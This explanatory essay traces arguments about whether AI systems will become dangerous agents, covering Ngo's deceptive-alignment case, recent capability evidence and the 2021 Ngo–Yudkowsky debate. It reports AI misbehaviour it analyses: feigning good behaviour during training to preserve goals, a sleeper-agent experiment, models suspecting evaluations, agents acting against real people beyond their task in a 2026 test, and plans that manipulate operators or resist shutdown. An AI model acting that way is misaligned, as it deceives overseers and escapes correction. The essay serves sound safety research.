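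The system would also come to plan towards "internally-represented goals", meaning that it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to outcomes the system favours. The clearest example is PlaNet, a model-based agent from 2018. It estimates the state of its environment, generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and scores the results with a learned reward model. If the reward model has learned to recognise desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. Ngo and colleagues take no firm position on how far ordinary networks already do something similar internally, but they expect it to become more common because planning makes good use of limited data.

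They then give two reasons to think that some of these goals will be broad in scope. InstructGPT, an early model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, which suggests it had learned a fairly general notion of obedience. "Follow instructions" may also be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions until a particular time", in which case training that favours simple solutions would favour the goal without a time limit.

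The largest addition to the 2020 argument is a way for training to reinforce large-scale goals even when every task is small. Imagine a system whose own goal favours one action while its trainers reward another. If it acts on its goal during training, it gets what it wants once, and training then changes the goal. If it plays along until training ends, it can pursue the goal indefinitely. Suppose the favoured action is worth 1 to the system each time, training lasts another T steps, and the system multiplies the value of an outcome by γ for every step of delay:

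value of acting now = 1

value of waiting = γ^T + γ^(T+1) + ... = γ^T / (1 − γ)

With T = 100 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, waiting is worth about 36.6, so the system cooperates during training, earns high reward throughout, and keeps its goal. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. With γ = 0.5, waiting is worth almost nothing, so the system pursues its goal immediately and training removes that goal.

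For a system to feign good behaviour during training, it has to develop a far-sighted goal before training has shaped it into something else, and it has to understand its situation well enough to play along. Ngo and colleagues point to an experiment by Hubinger and others, who trained language models to behave well until a given date and badly afterwards. In the largest models, the behaviour often survived later safety training. Because the experimenters trained the behaviour in deliberately, the result is evidence about how long such a disposition would last, but it gives little evidence about whether one would arise on its own.

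### What developers built

Much of step 3 has come true. Language models first became good at answering questions, and developers then used reinforcement learning to make them better at completing tasks. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes large scale-ups of this training and somewhat faster progress on agentic software tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the gains have come mostly where a computer can check the result, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Choosing a research direction is one example of a harder case, and running a company for ten years would presumably be another, so the tasks most likely to select for large-scale goals are also the hardest to train on.

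The evidence for self-awareness is strong, at least in the limited sense that models reason about their own situation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, since a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test would look the same as one that always behaves well.

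The best-known measure of planning is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, or 25 minutes at an 80% chance, according to figures relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. *METR Time Horizons* later put growth at about tenfold a year, a rate that would turn 2 hours 17 minutes into roughly 23 hours within a year. By June 2026, METR (2026) could no longer find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 with its 38 hardest software tasks. In the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

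These numbers do not measure how far ahead a model plans, because a task that takes a person a day may be one that a model can finish one small step at a time. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

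Results on whole projects are better evidence about coherence, since an AI has to keep working towards one result. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

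AI's performance looks less impressive in ordinary work inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Flexibility and consequentialism are weaker still, or at least harder to see. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, as one would expect of agents that execute plans better than they revise them. In METR's open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.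 A consequentialist has to judge which outcomes matter, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives a model little practice at this because someone else has already chosen those outcomes.

### Abilities and goals

Almost all of this is evidence of capability. A model that finishes a week-long project has shown that it can pursue an assigned goal for a week, but it may have no preferences about anything after the deadline. So the first three steps of Ngo's argument have held up fairly well, while there is much less evidence for the fourth, on which the danger depends.

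The most relevant evidence comes from cases where an AI pursues its task outside the setting people intended. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task. Ngo had suggested that goals come with unspoken context and that minds tend to notice when the context has changed. These agents either did not notice or did not stop. But pursuing an assigned task beyond its limits is still some way from having a goal about the far future, and the incident does not show that the agents had such a goal.

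A sceptic can also reply that the model is only imitating an agent. It was trained on many stories and plans by people with goals, so when a prompt calls for a determined hacker or project manager, it produces what such a character would do. Ngo and colleagues note that existing language models sometimes adopt goal-directed "personas", and that AutoGPT, a 2023 program, could make a chatbot set goals, form plans and act on them entirely in text.

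Whether a model has a goal of its own or is only playing a part matters little to the people it harms, since a model that plays a hacker well does the same damage as one that has a hacker's goals. The distinction matters more for deceptive alignment, which requires a goal that lasts from training into deployment. A model that takes up a new part with every prompt has no single goal to protect. Reinforcement learning could change that, however, because it strengthens whichever part earns the most reward, and a part that a model plays in every conversation would be hard to tell apart from a goal of its own.

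## The 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky

In September 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in a series of online chats whether an AI could be highly intelligent without being very agentic. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moderated. Between sessions, Ngo and Soares wrote summaries, and Yudkowsky corrected them, sometimes word by word.

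Ngo claimed that people could build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. He thought such AIs could make breakthroughs in alignment research before any AI became dangerous enough to take over. He now used "agency" to mean roughly having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods, a looser standard than his six criteria.

Yudkowsky disagreed, but he asked people not to present any one reply as his main argument, because he picks his arguments to fit what the other person doubts. He also kept striking out phrases like "will" and "need to", because he was describing what happens by default if people train AIs with something like current methods and have little time to find better ones. He said that somebody with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Showing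 that a safe design is possible therefore does not refute him.

### A task big enough to matter

Yudkowsky began with what people would need the AI to do. He expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years after it was built. After that, too many people could run a system that destroys the world. Somebody would have to prevent this during that initial period, through what he called a "pivotal act". His example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. He used this example only to show how powerful the act would have to be, not as a proposal.

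Ngo suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than designing nanomachines, since the AI would have to think about how to write AI code and about human psychology in great detail. Ngo also mentioned monitoring AGI projects closely enough for the US and China to trust each other, and producing evidence that would scare world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought that governments would never accept enough monitoring, and that persuasion on that scale was about the worst ability to try to align.

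Part of the disagreement is about how much an AI has to do. Yudkowsky joked that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. Ngo could be right that weak agents are possible even if Yudkowsky is right that they would not be enough.

### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo's main evidence was GPT-3, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex simulated worlds before they could reason.

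Ngo also thought humans were a misleading guide to AI. Evolution had shaped them more for survival than for science. Genes also pass on very little knowledge, so each person has to relearn most of what their parents knew, and this made humans better at handling novel tasks. Ngo expected that self-modelling, which is built into nearly every organism, and long-term memory would both be hard for an AI to develop without training pressure towards them. An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might interpret the data brilliantly but forget what it was doing after a week.

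Yudkowsky responded to the point about memory by citing TransformerXL, a language model. He recalled that it was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. A further tenfold increase would not have surprised him, though it would have surprised Ngo a little.

Yudkowsky replied to the broader claim with an analogy. A system trained to drive red cars very well will also have nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. Engineers can try to make it refuse blue cars, but never showing it one won't keep it from acquiring the ability. He argued that proving theorems, doing research and taking over the world likewise share deep problem-solving patterns, and that training tends to find a shared pattern before it finds separate solutions to many problems. His example was the human brain, which evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other humans,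 and went on to build nuclear power plants.

The analogy assumes that the tasks differ only superficially, which Ngo denied. The handaxes are better evidence, but they show that creatures selected for pursuing goals can learn mathematics. Yudkowsky needed to show that a system selected for mathematics would be close to pursuing goals in the world. He also said that people who don't understand how abilities work imagine them to be more separate than they are. Ngo said that such people also lump abilities together because humans happen to have them all, and Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, for example, might assume that anything able to see could also hear.

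They disagreed less about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought somebody could plausibly build a non-agentic superhuman theorem-prover by combining a huge stock of shallow patterns with an outer program that directs the search. He said that if a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would work on that immediately. He considered science harder because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and may also have to design experiments. Designing an experiment is already a form of planning, because it means searching for a set-up whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true. Ngo thought a system could have a little of this ability without having a lot. Yudkowsky cared less about the amount than about the machinery needed to have any.

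### Two senses of consequentialism

Much of the debate was about consequentialism, but the two men used the word differently. Ngo meant a trait of an agent, one of those in his list of criteria, while Yudkowsky meant a search through possible courses of events for those that score high, whatever does the searching. Yudkowsky gave the example of an imaginary malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind and wants nothing, but it would emit outputs that kill its builders if their deaths led to more paperclips.

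Ngo asked where in a cat the consequentialism was, and guessed that it was somewhere between recognising a mouse and moving to catch it. Yudkowsky replied that it was spread across the whole cat and its history. Each time a cat misses a mouse, parts of its brain change slightly. Later the cat may react without searching at that moment, but those earlier changes still direct its reaction towards the mouse. This is awkward for Ngo's preference for definitions based on what happens inside a system, since a researcher could inspect every neuron without finding a planner.

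To separate the two senses, Ngo described a planner that takes a situation and a goal and writes a plan for getting from one to the other. If the situation is hypothetical, the planner still has to work out what would lead to what, but it isn't trying to make anything happen. Ngo concluded that it does consequentialist reasoning but isn't a consequentialist. He reserved that label for a system that also uses such reasoning to choose actions that achieve its goals.

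Yudkowsky allowed that this planner was a coherent idea and might be somewhat safer. But he said that training on imaginary situations might not produce a system that cares only about imaginary situations. And if somebody types in the real situation, the planner becomes the danger people were worried about, without any change to its psychology. Soares noted that it would still only describe plans, whereas an agent would carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that one more line of code would remove that difference too. In his view, the danger came from the work the system was doing, and he compared asking for a planner that is not consequentialist to asking for water that isn't wet.

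Yudkowsky seems right about the plans. If a plan for curing a disease would also kill the people who follow it, it is dangerous whether or not the planner had desires. But giving the planner the real situation as input does not give it a reason to word its answer so that people will obey it, or to stop them from switching it off before the next question. Ngo's distinction still matters in that case, as long as nobody adds the extra line of code.

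Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% is lethal if the AI is designing nanomachines. He said the share would have to be so small that the AI never finishes working out how to kill its operators.

They also disagreed about whether an AI could have a rule as its goal. Ngo saw no reason why obedience should be a less natural goal than making paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour, and a rulebook that got the same results would need an unmanageable number of rules. Ngo accepted this point about rulebooks, but he had meant a general concept of obedience that the AI would apply intelligently. Yudkowsky put off explaining why he thought that was unnatural too. Soares later came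 closest to explaining this, using an analogy about lasers.

### Apples, oranges and lasers

The analogy builds on Yudkowsky's idea of coherence. Ngo's criterion of that name is about unity behind one plan, whereas Yudkowsky meant that an agent's choices do not work against one another. Suppose an agent pays five apples for something on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the two oranges for four apples. Over one round it has

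−5 + 4 = −1 apple

and no more oranges than before. If it started with 20 apples, it could do this 16 times before it had too few left to continue.

Training that rewards an agent for its fruit will tend to remove this habit. Yudkowsky argued that many such local corrections add up, until the system acts roughly as if it were maximising a utility function, even though no part of it enforces this. He compared the corrections to photons in a laser, which all point the same way. As with the traveller who pays for a round trip, the trade is a mistake only if the agent wants the fruit and not the trading. Training can settle what the agent wants where rewards are involved, but it is less clear what happens to preferences that training never acts on.

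Soares extended the comparison to plans. A plan that reliably forces history into a narrow range of outcomes must include ways to get back on course when things go wrong, much as a laser aimed at a distant target needs refocusing in fog. In his analogy, shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like putting a mirror in the way. People who want to be able to do either need the plan to overcome every obstacle except these two. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy. He added that participants in a workshop at his institute had spent several days trying to describe a powerful system that would let people switch it off and would not manipulate them into doing so, and had found a flaw in every proposal.

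The analogy explains why trainers cannot make an AI accept shutdown just by adding one more preference to a list. It applies fully only to plans that have to survive almost anything. Soares guessed that Ngo might accept the argument and still think people could save the world with weaker plans.

### Does Yudkowsky trust one abstraction too far?

In the next session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed Ngo's charge that Yudkowsky relied too much on single powerful ideas, when the real world tends to be messier than such ideas suggest. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and each improved version does the same. Deep learning went on to produce impressive systems without it. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was making the same mistake with consequentialism.

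Yudkowsky replied that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. He had always meant that self-improvement would take an AGI far beyond human level, and he still expected that. His mistake was to overlook a more boring route to powerful AI, which was to use far more computing power. Ngo answered that the original argument had also depended on a false premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted that it was better to state such premises explicitly.

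Ngo then asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky gave everyday examples, such as that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they look for another. Ngo thought these too obvious to count for much, because a really deep theory should also lead to insights in unexpected areas. Yudkowsky said there were only two known cases of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, so people had to reason from what they had already seen. He suspected Ngo of applying the standard selectively, since Ngo had not applied it to an essay in which Paul Christiano predicted more gradual progress.

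*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a later log in the same series, includes Ngo's clearest version of the complaint. He wanted to know whether consequentialism was a well-defined concept or only an evocative metaphor, and he considered predictions the next best test because Yudkowsky found the concept so hard to explain. Asking for predictions was reasonable, since Yudkowsky had said that understanding the concept might take homework exercises he did not know how to write, which leaves others little way to check whether he is applying it correctly. Ngo's 2025 theory of agents as coalitions of subagents continues this dispute, because it starts from a case that expected utility handles badly.

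### Ngo's own case

Ngo had spent most of the debate questioning Yudkowsky, so on 25 September he wrote out his own view. He began by noting that AI had mastered chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding with systems far less general than people had expected to need. He expected this trend to continue until after AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of science.

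Ngo also rejected a sharp line between memorising patterns and general intelligence. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to understand them at a higher level and infer some parts from others, so it gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted that he reached this view only after seeing the GPT models. Yudkowsky accepted the point about memorising but doubted that GPT-like designs could keep progressing until they matched the depth of human thought.

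The strongest argument for a sharp line is that humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not. Ngo argued that the two species' brains probably use much the same algorithms, because the brains are so similar and the species separated fairly recently. He attributed the gap to three differences: humans have brains several times larger, they have small adaptations of motivation and attention that help them learn from others (such as infants' focus on language), and they grow up in a rich culture. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so a later system will not suddenly gain from it as humans did.

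From this, Ngo predicted that if an AI trained only to answer questions reached human level, getting it to match people at other real-world tasks would be more like teaching chimpanzees science than teaching an adult a new subject. Beth Barnes, another participant, objected that predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Her objection weakens the analogy considerably, because predicting what each action would lead to is a large part of choosing one.

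Ngo expected three kinds of training to contribute to AGI: learning to predict data such as text, reinforcement learning on bounded tasks, and open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for achieving long-term goals in a rich environment. He attributed most of his probability of catastrophe to the third. He thought it was a long way off, because feedback on long-term goals arrives slowly and rich artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky agreed that keeping tasks bounded could help, but he did not expect the difficulty of building environments to slow progress much, since posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving one.

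By the end of the debate, Ngo had become more worried about AI, mainly because he was less optimistic about what governments would do. He had found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2022), took a position between the two. He agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with a very large impact require consequentialist reasoning, that this is a major source of danger, and that people will end up building AIs that produce such plans. He was more optimistic for three reasons. Measures like Ngo's planner might raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes deadly, perhaps beyond what people need for a pivotal act. The AI's reasoning might serve a good enough goal without much effort. And people might agree not to do the riskiest things. Shah wished the two had spent more time on whether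 an AI could do better alignment research without being dangerous. When he called Ngo's view on this plausible in a draft, Yudkowsky objected that the work itself would make such an AI dangerous, however the AI did it.

### The forecasts and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and thinks this is probably more than people have ever written in it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof are correct.

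This fits Ngo's forecast of superhuman theorem-proving, but it isn't evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky said in a comment on Ngo's write-up that he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He did not extend this to designing nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem.

The kind of system that found the proof is more informative. Yudkowsky imagined that an AI might prove great theorems safely if it were a shallow mind that had practised mathematics and little else. Claude is a general model that people also use as an agent to write software and carry out long projects. Someone who believed that mathematics and agency rely on shared problem-solving patterns would expect to find both in the same system. But developers had trained their models to act as well as to reason, so the combination does not show that either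 ability leads to the other. A better test would be whether a model trained only on mathematics was also good at pursuing goals in the world.

The goal also came from people. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. It failed, but improved a longstanding bound on a related problem. In the later effort, Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude outpaced him near the end. Claude proved the hypothesis using the computers it already had, whereas the AI in the old thought experiment turns the planet into computing hardware. Ngo would expect this of a system that had learned to solve problems by thinking about them, though the proof turned out not to require more hardware.

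Yudkowsky called the result the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He expected the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including making better AI. This is consistent with what he said in 2021, since the methods behind a theorem can have the power to change the world even if the theorem itself does not.

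Some of Yudkowsky's other forecasts have fared less well. In 2021 he suspected that stacking more layers on GPT-3 would not by itself lead to a GPT-6 that was a true AGI, because GPT-3 had not learned deep enough patterns. Later models built on that approach can do much more than his description of shallow memorisation would suggest. But developers also added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so nobody has tested whether more layers alone would have been enough. He also said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised, but companies now sell rides in driverless taxis. He had softened that forecast two months after making it, saying only that such an outcome would not surprise him.

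Perhaps the most useful forecast concerns a task that Yudkowsky did not think an AI could do without the world ending: making two strawberries that are identical down to the level of their cells and putting them on a plate. This would require inventing a new field of engineering in which simulating everything in full detail would take a great deal of computation, and he expected the first system capable of it to be one of the laser-like planners. Ngo thought this was a reasonable place to draw the line. If an AI did it safely, that would be much better evidence for Ngo's side than the Riemann proof, because Yudkowsky had said in advance that he did not expect it.
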